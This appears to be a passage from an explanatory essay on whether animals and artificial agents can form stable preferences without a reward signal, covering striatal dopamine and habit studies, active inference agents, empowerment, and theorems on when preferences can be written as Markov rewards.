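- The response shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning angle did not account for the decline.
- It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice for the same sound on the previous trial.
- When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the response to the same movement grew.
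- Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected made no significant difference.

The white-noise test is the most informative of these because the two theories predict opposite results. A new sound predicts little reward, so a reward-based response to it should fall, as it did in the ventral striatum. A new sound also gives the mouse no reason to expect a particular movement, so an action prediction error should rise.

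Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain as mice left the central port, on trials when the sound favoured the opposite side. Over the session, the mice increasingly chose that side. The light did not bias their choice on the same trial, so it seems to have changed what they learned instead of pushing them to move. Triggering release when the mice reached the side port did not shift their choices. The mice also did not seek out or avoid a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it felt neither good nor bad.

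Natural variation in the dopamine signal supported the same conclusion. After a larger response, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice, and its next path to the port was more similar to its last.

These results are strong evidence that the tail receives a teaching signal that does not measure reward, but the link between natural dopamine and repeated choices rests on four mice. The signal is also noisy. A statistical model of the task's events explained a median of only 5.5% of the variation in recordings from the tail, compared with 31.3% in the ventral striatum, so most of the dopamine activity in the tail is still unexplained.

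Other laboratories found that air puffs and loud noises release dopamine in the tail, and proposed instead that this dopamine signals errors in predicting threats. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threats in the same mice that showed the movement signal. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals, which fits recent genetic work but still needs a direct test.

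Dopamine elsewhere in the striatum isn't purely about reward either. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats learning that one neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting these cues as well as errors in predicting reward, including in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum. So the striatum doesn't divide neatly into a front that handles reward and a tail that handles actions.

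### How the mice still depended on reward

Greenstreet and colleagues also built a model with two controllers, one trained by reward prediction errors and the other by action prediction errors. The action-trained controller could not learn the task alone. It kept going left and right about equally often, whatever the sound. The reward-trained controller could learn the task alone, but the two learned it faster together. Once reward had made the correct choice more common, repetition strengthened it further.

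The results in mice fit this account. Early in training, using light to switch off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect on the mice's choices. An effect appeared once they were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time, and it grew as they became experts. In expert mice, a drug that silenced the tail of the striatum impaired performance, while the same drug in the dorsomedial striatum did not.

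Reward therefore selected the pairing of sound and movement, and repetition preserved it. Greenstreet and colleagues accept that the stored pairing reflects long-term value in a sense, since the mouse first repeated the action because doing so was rewarded. They also cite work on the primate counterpart of the tail, where associations between stimuli and actions lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement.

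One part of the mouse brain may therefore learn without reward, as defined at the start, even though the mouse as a whole learns with it. PaN, by contrast, comes to favour the better lever without a second controller.

### Repetition in people

Habits are surprisingly hard to induce in people in a laboratory. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) reports that only one study had made people insensitive to devaluation through long training, and that two larger studies failed to replicate the result. Nebe and colleagues therefore varied how often people made a response separately from how much it paid. In another task, they told people how often to choose each option and did not pay them for their choices.

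The more often people had chosen an option in training, the stronger their habit was when tested. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which makes the finding more credible. But people who showed strong habits on one test did not reliably show them on others, and none of the tests predicted the habits that people reported in daily life. Frequency clearly affects choice, but these experiments may not have measured what people ordinarily mean by a habit.

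More recent work casts doubt on how much of human reward learning involves value. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants who learned which response to give to each stimulus. A fast working-memory process and a slower, habit-like one explained their choices best, and neither worked like a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) modelled habits as whole sequences of actions and found that they strengthened through repetition alone.

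These results come from comparing models, though, and they depend on the task. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* presents evidence that people do use cached values in a different task, where a first choice leads to a second. They also plan over chained sequences of actions, which can look like habit. People probably use several of these processes, and an experiment that detects one doesn't rule out the others.

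### Hungry and thirsty mice

In all of these experiments, either one response was better than another or the experimenter decided how often people made it. An animal that is equally hungry and thirsty, and equally close to food and water, has no better option. Philosophers call this the problem of Buridan's ass, after an imaginary donkey that starves because it can't decide.

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) studied mice that were both hungry and thirsty. Each mouse faced two spouts with its head held still. An odour signalled that it could lick one spout for a drop of liquid food or the other for a drop of water. The mouse made hundreds of these choices, until it wanted neither.

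These mice chose food many times in a row, suddenly switched to water, and stayed with water for a while before switching back. A mouse that always chose what it needed more would soon alternate between the two. When their hunger and thirst were roughly equal, the mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. Across 22 sessions with 15 mice, the lengths of these bouts fitted a roughly 6% chance of switching at each choice, or an average bout of about 16 choices. The previous choice predicted the next one much better than the mouse's needs did.

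The needs did still matter. As one need grew relative to the other, the mice became more likely to choose what would satisfy it. (The researchers measured hunger and thirst at each moment by how much food and water the mouse went on to collect before it stopped, so these are estimates made afterwards.)

Richman and colleagues also recorded from many brain regions at once. About 20% of neurons carried information about the next choice in the second before the odour arrived, when the mouse couldn't know whether the next odour would signal a reward. The researchers could predict the choice with high accuracy from all the recorded neurons together, but less accurately just before a switch.

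They modelled this activity as a ball rolling over a landscape with a well for food, a well for water and an area for other needs. In each small step of time, the ball's position x changes by

Δx = −g · ∇E(x) + σ · ξ

where ∇E(x) is the slope of the landscape at x, ξ is random noise, and g and σ set the strength of the slope and the noise. Hunger deepens the food well and thirst deepens the water well. Eating makes the food well shallower. Whichever area the ball is in when the odour arrives determines which spout the mouse licks.

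The model predicts that a mouse made to wait longer between choices should switch more often, because the ball has more time to wander, and the data broadly matched this. It also predicts that a burst of artificial thirst should only sometimes change a mouse's choice. When the researchers stimulated thirst neurons for ten seconds in mice that were hungry but not thirsty, the mice sometimes switched to water and sometimes kept eating. After a switch, they often kept choosing water for ten seconds or more after the stimulation ended.

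### What the noise does in mice and in PaN

Without noise, both PaN and the model mouse would keep the same choice forever. Richman and colleagues report that the ball in the mouse model gets stuck in one well when the slope is too strong relative to the noise. As in PaN, too much noise causes constant switching, while a moderate amount produces long bouts with sudden switches between them, without a separate component to trigger the switches.

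In PaN, the noise also alters the connection that sustains the choice, whereas in the mouse model it only moves the ball. Only hunger, thirst and other needs reshape the wells, and eating and drinking reduce hunger and thirst. The mouse's behaviour therefore changes its own landscape in a way that makes sense for the mouse. Iizuka and Di Paolo wanted this from a theory of preference, and a settled PaN network lacks it.

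The bouts also differ from habits. In the habit rule, every repetition strengthens the chosen action, so a mouse should become less likely to switch the longer a bout has lasted. But the chance of switching stayed at 6%, so a mouse was as likely to switch after its tenth drop of food in a row as after its second. This is evidence against habit as the cause of the bouts, but it isn't decisive, because a habit that reached full strength within two or three choices would look much the same.

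Whether these mice computed value depends on what counts as value. The model includes no comparison of the worth of food and water at the moment of choice, because the ball's position already determines which one the mouse picks. But the depth of each well depends on how much the mouse needs what is in it, so need biases the choice indirectly. Satisfying a need is much like devaluing the reward in a devaluation test, which the mouse passes.

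### Flies that turn left

Fruit flies show an even simpler kind of lasting choice. Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015), in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, tracked hundreds of individual flies as they explored, and found that some mostly turned left and others mostly turned right. Each fly kept its tendency for life. The tendency appeared even in inbred strains of almost genetically identical flies, and left-turning parents did not pass it on to their offspring.

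Neither left nor right brought more reward, so a difference in value probably isn't the cause. Inheritance doesn't explain the direction either, so small accidents of development are the most likely source. Buchanan and colleagues traced the strength of the tendency to particular neurons in the central complex, a part of the fly brain that helps plan movement.

PaN is a close parallel because a network's random starting connections affect which of two equal signals it comes to prefer. But a fly that always leans left because of how its brain grew has a bias in the sense used here, and may not be committed to anything on its left. The study shows that animals can differ for life in what they choose without computing value, but not that they care about the difference.

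### The case for a single value code

Amitai Shenhav, who co-wrote *Habits without Values*, has since argued that value drives far more behaviour than the habit model might suggest. *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) reports a talk he gave in March 2026. He hypothesises that people and other animals act to reach states they expect will feel better and to avoid states they expect will feel worse. On this view, affect, meaning how good or bad something feels, is the one quantity behind all motivated behaviour, and goals are a description that an observer adds afterwards.

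Shenhav's main argument is that if a brain pursued reward, information and other objectives through separate systems, it would need something to settle conflicts between them. The theory would then have to explain how that internal decision-maker chooses. A common scale avoids this problem because the strongest pull wins, without a separate decision-maker.

He also doubts that habits cover much of ordinary life. A stored response works only in situations the animal has already met, and even brushing one's teeth involves interruptions and competing aims. In his account, people look a short way ahead, predict how the likely outcomes would feel, act, and then look again. They may act largely to avoid outcomes that would feel bad, as when a listener stays in a dull lecture partly because walking out would feel terrible.

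The argument about conflict is weaker than it seems, because two influences can share control without a common measure of worth if they both act on the same movement. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, the reward-trained connections that select actions decay once rewards stop being surprising, and the repeated pairing takes over without a separate process to transfer control. In the landscape model, hunger and thirst compete by shaping the same surface.

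Shenhav's doubt about how far habits extend is harder to dismiss, because the evidence for value-free learning comes mostly from simple tasks repeated hundreds of times, such as a mouse choosing between two ports with very little to interrupt it. The value-free account explains how a choice persists in such settings, but it explains much less about how a person chooses in a new situation.

The philosopher Rosa Cao asked at the talk whether this is just reinforcement learning with affect as the reward. Shenhav partly agreed, but said the agent optimises differently because it doesn't need to know the value of every possible action in advance. Hadi also reports a prediction that could count against the hypothesis if it proves false. The same representation of an outcome should drive both an animal's reflexes and its deliberate choices, whereas most researchers assume that the two rely on separate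 representations.

Experiments on repetition could separate the views more directly, but a defender of the single code can reasonably reply to most of them that repeating an action might make it feel better. Nebe and colleagues cite evidence that merely choosing an item can raise its value to the chooser, so an unrewarded habit could still depend on value. The light-stimulated mice are the best evidence against this reply. Dopamine in the tail of their striatum made them repeat a response to a sound, yet they showed no liking for a place where they received the same stimulation. If repetition worked by making things feel better, the place should have become more attractive too. The test isn't conclusive, because the response to the sound could come to feel better without the place doing so. A stronger test would be to devalue the reward after the stimulation and check whether the bias remains.

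## Can a goal be a learned expectation or a target state instead of a reward?

In Shenhav's account, a single scale of good and bad underlies everything an animal does. In active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the agent instead acts to make its observations match the ones it expects or prefers, so its goal is a description of what it should observe. Other designs treat a goal as a state to reach. Neither active inference nor these designs need a separate reward signal, though some of them use something very similar in its place.

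### Preferences as probabilities

Suppose a designer wants an agent to keep the lamp on the lever box lit. In reinforcement learning, the designer could give the agent a coin for every round with the lamp on. In active inference, the designer gives the agent a probability distribution over observations, such as 0.9 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for a dark one. These numbers describe what a good plan should bring about, not a forecast of what will happen.

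The agent then predicts where each plan would lead and picks a plan with a low expected free energy:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, use this form, in which the terms have the following meanings:

- *Risk* is the gap between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers.
- *Ambiguity* is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. It is higher in fog than in a well-lit room.
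- *Novelty* is how much the agent expects to learn about how the world works, including where its actions lead.

Risk is the sum, over all outcomes, of q × ln(q/p), where q is the predicted probability of an outcome and p is its preferred probability. A plan certain to light the lamp has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. A plan certain to leave it dark has a risk of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. The agent lights the lamp unless the dark plan is better by more than 2.19 on the other two terms combined, for example because the agent would learn a lot from it.

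### Learning preferences by counting

Usually the designer writes the preferences. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, built an agent that learns them from whatever it happens to encounter. Their method, Pepper, has five steps:

1. A neural network learns a model of the world from random behaviour. The researchers then freeze the network, so only the preferences can change.
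2. The agent starts with an equal count for every outcome, which means it has no preference.
3. During an episode, the agent repeatedly acts on the plan with the lowest expected free energy and stores what it encounters.
4. After the episode, it adds what it encountered to the counts, multiplied by a learning rate.
5. The new counts determine its preferences in the next episode.

Suppose the world has plain, sub-goal and goal tiles, each with a starting count of 1, and the learning rate is 1. In the first episode the agent sees them 6, 2 and 1 times, so the counts become 7, 3 and 2. Dividing each count by the total of 12 gives preferences of about 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. The agent now prefers plain tiles because it has seen them most.

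The preferences also become harder to change. After the first episode, one more sighting of the goal tile would raise its share from 0.17 to 0.23. After ten such episodes, the counts are 61, 21 and 11, and one more sighting would raise the share only from 0.118 to 0.128.

Sajid and colleagues compare this update to Hebbian learning. The update also resembles Miller and colleagues' habit rule, since in both cases the more often something happens, the more likely it is to happen again. But Pepper counts outcomes instead of actions. If something blocks the usual path to a familiar place, a Pepper agent can plan another route, whereas an agent acting from habit can only repeat the old movement.

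Sajid and colleagues tested Pepper in Frozen Lake, a standard grid of tiles that an agent crosses while avoiding holes. The usual version gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.25 for falling into a hole. They removed both, added a sub-goal tile, and in some tests rearranged the map during the episode. They measured exploration by the distance between the agent's paths in different episodes.

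| How often the map changed | Behaviour of agents that learned preferences over states |
|---|---|
| Never | stayed in a small area and became more certain of their preferences |
| Every 20 steps | explored most, often on long paths |
| Every step | went straight to one of two favourite places |

In the constant world, the agents saw the same things repeatedly, came to prefer them and therefore stayed. When the map changed every 20 steps, they kept encountering unfamiliar states, so their preferences stayed spread out. When it changed at every step, the agents settled down again, which is the most surprising result. Sajid and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents can ignore noise. The agents' preference for the two places is stable in the sense defined earlier, since it persisted even though the map kept changing.

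An agent that minimised expected free energy without learning any preferences also explored more when the map changed, so the changing map doesn't isolate the effect of learned preferences. In another version of Pepper, agents learned preferences over the reward reading, which they treated as an ordinary observation. Some came to prefer sub-goal tiles to plain ones, but plain tiles covered much of the map, which biased the counts towards them. The amount of change made no clear difference.

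*Modelling non-reinforced preferences using selective attention* describes Nore, a 2022 successor to Pepper that is more selective about what it learns from. Nore mixes real experiences with ones imagined by its world model, then uses attention to choose which of these memories should update its preferences. Its designers compared the two agents in Frozen Lake and present Nore as a way to produce preferences that favour exploration.

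An agent can also learn to prefer its own survival. Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, used the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must keep flapping to stay in the air and fly through gaps between pipes. They hid the game's reward from the agent but gave it a signal that was 1 while it was in play and 0 otherwise. The agent estimated from its recent history how often the signal was 1, and it preferred common values.

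Ovalle and Lucas gave the agent a signal about its survival, and neither of the signal's values, 1 or 0, was good or bad at the start. At first the bird survived for roughly 19 to 62 time steps without any skill, which was enough to make 1 the common value. If the signal has been 1 on 49 of the last 50 steps, the surprise of another 1 is −ln(0.98), or about 0.02, and the surprise of a 0 is about 3.9. The agent therefore learned to avoid crashing, and longer survival strengthened the preference further. But Ovalle and Lucas chose the signal, and a preference for something else, such as the height of the pipes, might not have kept the bird in the air.

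### Is a preference a reward in logarithms?

One objection is that a preferred probability serves the same purpose as a reward. The logarithms of the preferred probabilities for the three tiles are −0.54 for plain, −1.39 for sub-goal and −1.79 for goal. These values look like a reward function because each is attached to an outcome and is higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, prominent researchers in active inference, acknowledge in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) that log preferences can be read as rewards, and rewards as log preferences. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) notes that a modeller can recast any scheme that optimises something as one that minimises surprise, by making the best values the agent's preferences. Describing an agent in terms of preferences is therefore no evidence that it lacks a reward.

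The same numbers don't guarantee the same choices, however. Suppose the agent can see every state, has nothing left to learn, and must choose between two plans. The first always leads to a plain tile. The second leads to a plain, sub-goal or goal tile, with probabilities of 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17 respectively.

An agent that maximises the log preferences as a reward picks the first plan, which earns −0.54, over the second, which earns −0.96 on average. An agent that minimises risk picks the second plan. That plan's predicted outcomes match the preferences exactly, so its risk is 0. The first plan has a risk of 0.54 because it always produces the favourite outcome instead of the preferred spread of outcomes.

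Da Costa and colleagues showed that this difference disappears as an agent cares more about reward. They set the preferences proportional to exp(βR), where R is a state's reward and β is how strongly the agent cares about reward. If R is the log preference in the example, raising β from 1 to 5 changes the preferences to about 0.984, 0.014 and 0.002. The certain plan now has a risk of 0.02 and the mixed plan a risk of 1.16, so both agents choose the certain plan. In the limit as β grows, any action sequence that minimizes expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent picks the one that spreads probability most evenly over future states.

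Even with extreme preferences, the standard version of active inference is only guaranteed to choose the best action when it plans one step ahead. It scores sequences of actions fixed in advance. Suppose a left door leads at random to one of two rooms. In one room, the agent must press an upper button to get a coin, and in the other, a lower button. A right door leads to a room that gives a coin 60% of the time, whatever the agent does. Any fixed sequence through the left door earns a coin half the time, so the standard agent goes right. But an agent that will see which room it has entered can press the correct button, so going left would earn a coin every time.

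A newer version, sophisticated inference, plans backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well at each later step, given what it finds. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this version maximises reward over any finite number of steps if β is taken to its limit, the agent knows how its actions change the world, and it infers the current state exactly.

Reward maximisation is a special case of active inference. In general, expected free energy depends on how uncertain the agent is as well as on what it encounters, and a reward attached only to states cannot capture that. The agent may explore to learn something and stop once it has learned it. Da Costa and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often adds a separate bonus for information, whereas in active inference the drive to explore is already part of expected free energy. This makes the theory tidier,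 but it is weak evidence that the agent has no reward, because a designer can still add an information bonus to a reinforcement-learning agent.

A better reply is that preferences can be learned. A Pepper agent can come to prefer one corner of the lake even though no designer chose that corner and nothing marked it as good when the agent first visited it. By the definitions used here, Pepper learns without reward, but it's unclear whether it also acts without reward, because it compares plans by a score that includes log preferences.

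### How the choice of preferences changes behaviour

Torresan and colleagues found that researchers had paid little attention to how designers should choose the preference distribution. They tested four kinds of agent on a nine-tile grid, using ten agents of each kind and 200 episodes. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. It compared 256 four-move plans, only six of which led to the goal.

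"Hard" preferences put almost all the probability on one tile, while "soft" ones spread it over nearby tiles too. Some agents had a separate preference for each time step, which marked out a route. All ten agents with hard preferences and a route reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences and a route took longer to learn and sometimes failed later. Without a route, both kinds of agent learned more slowly, and their success fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering. In most episodes after that, at least 60% of them reached the goal. But they discovered all six successful plans and learned more about the grid.

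The fall happened partly because an unfamiliar plan can look less risky than one that works. Suppose an agent prefers the goal tile with probability 0.9 and each of the other eight with probability 0.0125. A familiar plan passes through three other tiles before reaching the goal. Each of those tiles has a risk of 4.38, so the plan's total risk is about 13.3. If the agent doesn't know where another plan leads and treats all nine tiles as equally likely at every step, that plan's risk is 1.71 per step, or 6.8 over four steps. The agent's overall score also penalises plans with uncertain results, but Torresan and colleagues found that this didn't always compensate.

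This behaviour differs from maximising a fixed reward for reaching the corner. It pushed the agents to try plans they had neglected, though it is hardly an advantage in a grid with nine tiles. Torresan and colleagues still agree with the objection on the main point. They write that choosing the preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function", with hard preferences acting as sparse rewards and a marked route as intermediate rewards. They also argue that minimising free energy does not by itself give an agent goals.

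### The dark room

The dark room problem, in which an agent avoids surprise by staying where nothing happens, shows why an agent's preferences matter. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) formally defines a dark room as a state with minimal emission entropy, meaning that its observations are as predictable as possible.

The ambiguity term measures emission entropy, so it makes a dark room attractive, and only novelty and risk can give the agent a reason to leave. Novelty works for a while, because an agent that has never opened the door expects to learn something by opening it, but that incentive disappears once the agent knows what is outside.

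Risk is the more lasting answer, because an animal that prefers to be fed and warm finds a cold room without food surprising relative to those preferences, however predictable the room is. If the preferred probability of going hungry is 0.01, certain hunger has a risk of about 4.6 at every step. But this answer works only if the animal has suitable preferences, and the theory doesn't explain where they come from.

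An agent's preferences may come from evolution. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) mentions the hypothesis that humans evolved to leave dark rooms because doing so helped them survive, but describes it as uncertain. If the hypothesis is right, selection supplied the preferences, even if the agent needs no reward during its lifetime.

Learning the preferences from experience can make the problem worse, because agents can learn to prefer something very close to a dark room. Sajid and colleagues also put Pepper agents in a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. The agents came to strongly prefer looking at the grey walls, even though the floor pattern kept changing. Those that started next to a wall stayed there, because they had seen a lot of grey early on, so their counts grew quickly and their model predicted the walls well.

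The world can also make staying still impossible. The bird in Flappy Bird falls if it does nothing, so it can't learn from its history to prefer inactivity for long. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* instead pits a controller that seeks predictable states against a rival that seeks surprising ones. Its proof assumes that dark rooms exist throughout the world and that the controller can always reach one within a fixed number of steps. Under these conditions, an agent behaving optimally visits dark rooms all over the world and never settles in one.

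### An agent that keeps its options open

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes an agent that plans to reach states and chooses among them without a reward signal. This "self-preserving agent" has a position in the world and internal states, such as its energy level. If it neglects its internal states, it can enter a state it can never leave, which amounts to death.

Ringstrom's equations calculate where and when an agent will end up after following a plan to reach a goal, whereas most planning methods in reinforcement learning calculate the value of each state. The agent also uses these results to forecast its internal states, so it can tell whether a long trip would leave it without energy. It can join several plans and forecast the result.

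This tells the agent how to reach a goal but not which goal to choose. For that, Ringstrom uses empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps.

Suppose an agent can reach 16 states, which gives it an empowerment of 4 bits. If collecting a key would let it reach 64 states, its empowerment would rise to 6 bits, a gain of 2 bits. Starving would leave it with one state and an empowerment of 0. The agent picks the sequence of plans with the largest gain, so it collects keys and avoids starvation without a reward for doing either. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops the example of the key further. It acknowledges that replacing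 rewards with tasks still leaves the question of why a task is worth doing, and it offers gains in empowerment as the explanation.

Some things are more natural to describe as states to track than as rewards to add up. If a game character can carry at most 999 coins, a running total of rewards keeps growing after the purse is full, while a "coins in purse" state stops at 999. The agent can also use that state later to plan its spending. But a reinforcement-learning designer could add the purse to the agent's state too, so the example shows a difference in method more than it proves that rewards can't handle this case.

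A more serious problem is that empowerment itself looks like a reward. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains that nobody has to specify a reward, because how actions change the world determines how empowered the agent is in every state. Yet it also calls empowerment a "universal utility" and an intrinsic reward. Ringstrom's agent receives no reward signal, but it scores plans and chooses the one with the highest score.

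The forum post *Reward is not necessary* presented Ringstrom's paper as evidence against the idea that ideal agents maximise expected utility. One commenter raised the related objection that reward and utility are different concepts, so an agent could maximise utility without reward. The poster answered that an agent that always seeks empowerment isn't maximising any quantity summed over its lifetime. That would distinguish it from an agent that maximises return, but not from one that chooses by score.

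All these agents also plan globally, using more information than is available at a single connection. Pepper uses a model of the world to predict the results of whole plans, Torresan and colleagues' agents compare 256 plans at once, and Ringstrom's agent calculates how many futures remain open to it. Pepper's counting rule resembles Hebbian learning, but the planner that uses the counts does not. So these agents can do without a reward signal, but they don't show that local rules alone can produce goals.

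### Steering towards a target

The forum post *On Goal-Models* suggests that an agent might have a goal without scoring outcomes. Its goal would be a goal-model, which represents how the agent wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how the world is. The post contrasts this with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world.

Its simplest example is a rocket locked on to a target. The rocket checks whether it is on course and corrects any error, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. If it points 3 degrees too far left, the error shows both how far to turn and which way. A reward based only on the size of the error would be the same at 3 degrees left and 3 degrees right, so an agent learning from it would have to find the correct direction by trial and error.

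A less mechanical example is an architect who has an ideal cathedral in mind. The architect may see what would bring the building closer to that ideal without being able to score every other cathedral or say which gambles between two of them would be acceptable. This plausibly describes how people pursue some goals. But an architect who has to choose between a better roof and a better tower needs some way to compare them. The post, which calls its own idea "fairly inchoate", doesn't explain how a goal-model would provide one.

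Steering also works best close to the target. A student who wants to run a large company can't get there by correcting small errors, and must first choose among very different plans. The post suggests that people make these choices by steering too, to keep their lives consistent with an identity such as "I'm a good person". When a commenter asked where identities come from, someone replied that they come from whatever brought neurochemical rewards in the past. On that view, a person can steer toward a target without consulting a reward, even though reward helped set the target.

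Another commenter offered the decision transformer as a working model. It is a neural network that learns to predict recorded games, including the players' actions. A user specifies an outcome, such as a win, and the network produces the actions it predicts for a game that ended that way. It has no reward function while it acts, and it may not be able to estimate its chance of winning. According to the commenter, it plays reasonably well but doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to produce the outcome, partly because it can confuse actions that cause a win with actions that only tend to accompany one.

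## Can every stable preference be written as a reward function?

Steering towards a target and matching a preferred distribution don't need a reward signal, but a sceptic can say that they differ from maximising reward only in how we describe them. Light passing from air into water takes the path of least time, so a physicist can predict the path by minimising travel time, even though nothing in the light measures it. An agent might likewise behave exactly as if it were maximising a reward that it never receives or stores. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats an agent's utility function this way, as something outside the agent that defines the designer's problem. The agent may contain a copy of the function but doesn't have to.

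On this view, PaN may still have a goal in Sutton's sense, because the lack of a reward in its rules is only a fact about how it is built. The view depends on the mathematical claim that every stable preference has a reward function that ranks the options in the same order. Whether the claim is true depends on how consistent the preference is and how much of the past the reward may take into account.

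### From a ranking to a utility

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can represent a ranking of gambles. Their theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
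- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change their order.
- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If all four axioms hold, every outcome has a utility, and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Suppose a mouse ranks food above water and water above nothing, and is indifferent between a guaranteed drop of water and a 60% chance of food. If food has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, water must have utility 0.6, so the mouse should prefer a 70% chance of food to the water. Only the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary.

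In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues apply this theorem to histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories. This definition doesn't involve the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur.

A utility for histories immediately gives a kind of reward. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, the reward for t is

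r = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating them generally takes a complete memory of the past, which no real agent or observer has. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

### The extra condition on time

Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward requires exactly one more axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. For any step t and any two continuations A and B, the agent must prefer "t, then A" to "t, then B" by γ(t) times as much as it prefers A to B. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step, but it can't depend on what follows.

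A ranking contains no amounts, so Bowling and colleagues state the condition as indifference between two gambles. When γ(t) is 1, they are coin flips:

1. Heads gives t and then A, and tails gives B alone.
2. Heads gives t and then B, and tails gives A alone.

The agent has a 50% chance of going through t in both flips, and the axiom makes it indifferent to which continuation t delays.

The form of the reward follows in two lines. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The condition then becomes u(t, then h) − r(t) = γ(t) × u(h), or

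u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying this repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. If γ is the same for every step, this is the ordinary return. If γ is always 1, it is the plain sum of the rewards. A step with a γ of 0 ends the task, because later rewards no longer count.

By the theorem, preferences have a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. The preferences also determine the discount, so a designer who already knows what they want can't choose it separately. Bowling and colleagues therefore state exactly which goals Sutton's claim covers, without confirming or refuting it.

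### Two rooms that no reward can handle

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, that in some environments there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Such tasks exist whether the designer specifies them as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of sequences of steps.

Their main example has two rooms, each with a left and a right lever. The agent starts in the first room, and either lever sends it to the other room. The designer accepts only the two policies that use a different lever in each room: left in the first and right in the second, or right in the first and left in the second.

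Let a and b be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and c and d the rewards for left and right in the second. The agent is in the first room on rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on, so a reward there has total weight P = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …. A reward in the second room has total weight Q = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + ….

| First room | Second room | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | yes | Pa + Qd |
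| right | left | yes | Pb + Qc |
| left | left | no | Pa + Qc |
| right | right | no | Pb + Qd |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to Pa + Pb + Qc + Qd, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with a return of V each. Then the returns of the unacceptable policies also add up to 2V. Neither can be more than V, the highest possible return, so both are exactly V. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal.

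The same sum also rules out a reward function that gives both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones, even if the two acceptable policies have different returns. Under such a function, the acceptable pair would have a larger total return than the unacceptable pair.

The reason is that optimal actions can be recombined state by state. One acceptable policy pulls left in the first room, and the other pulls left in the second. If both policies are optimal, pulling left is optimal in each room, so an agent that pulls left in both rooms is also acting optimally. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount or the way the levers move the agent doesn't help.

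Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth axiom. The designer prefers that the agent go right in the second room if it went left in the first, and left if it went right. Under the axiom, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it.

In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, the only acceptable policy is to pull right in the first room and left in the second, but pulling right keeps the agent in the first room forever. No reward can make this policy better than "right in both rooms", because the two produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal should concern what actually happens. That seems reasonable for most goals, although a designer may sensibly care what a machine would do in an emergency that never occurs.

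Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, at least some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or correctly reports that none exists. It computes how often each policy takes each action in each state, then searches for rewards that put the policies in the required order.

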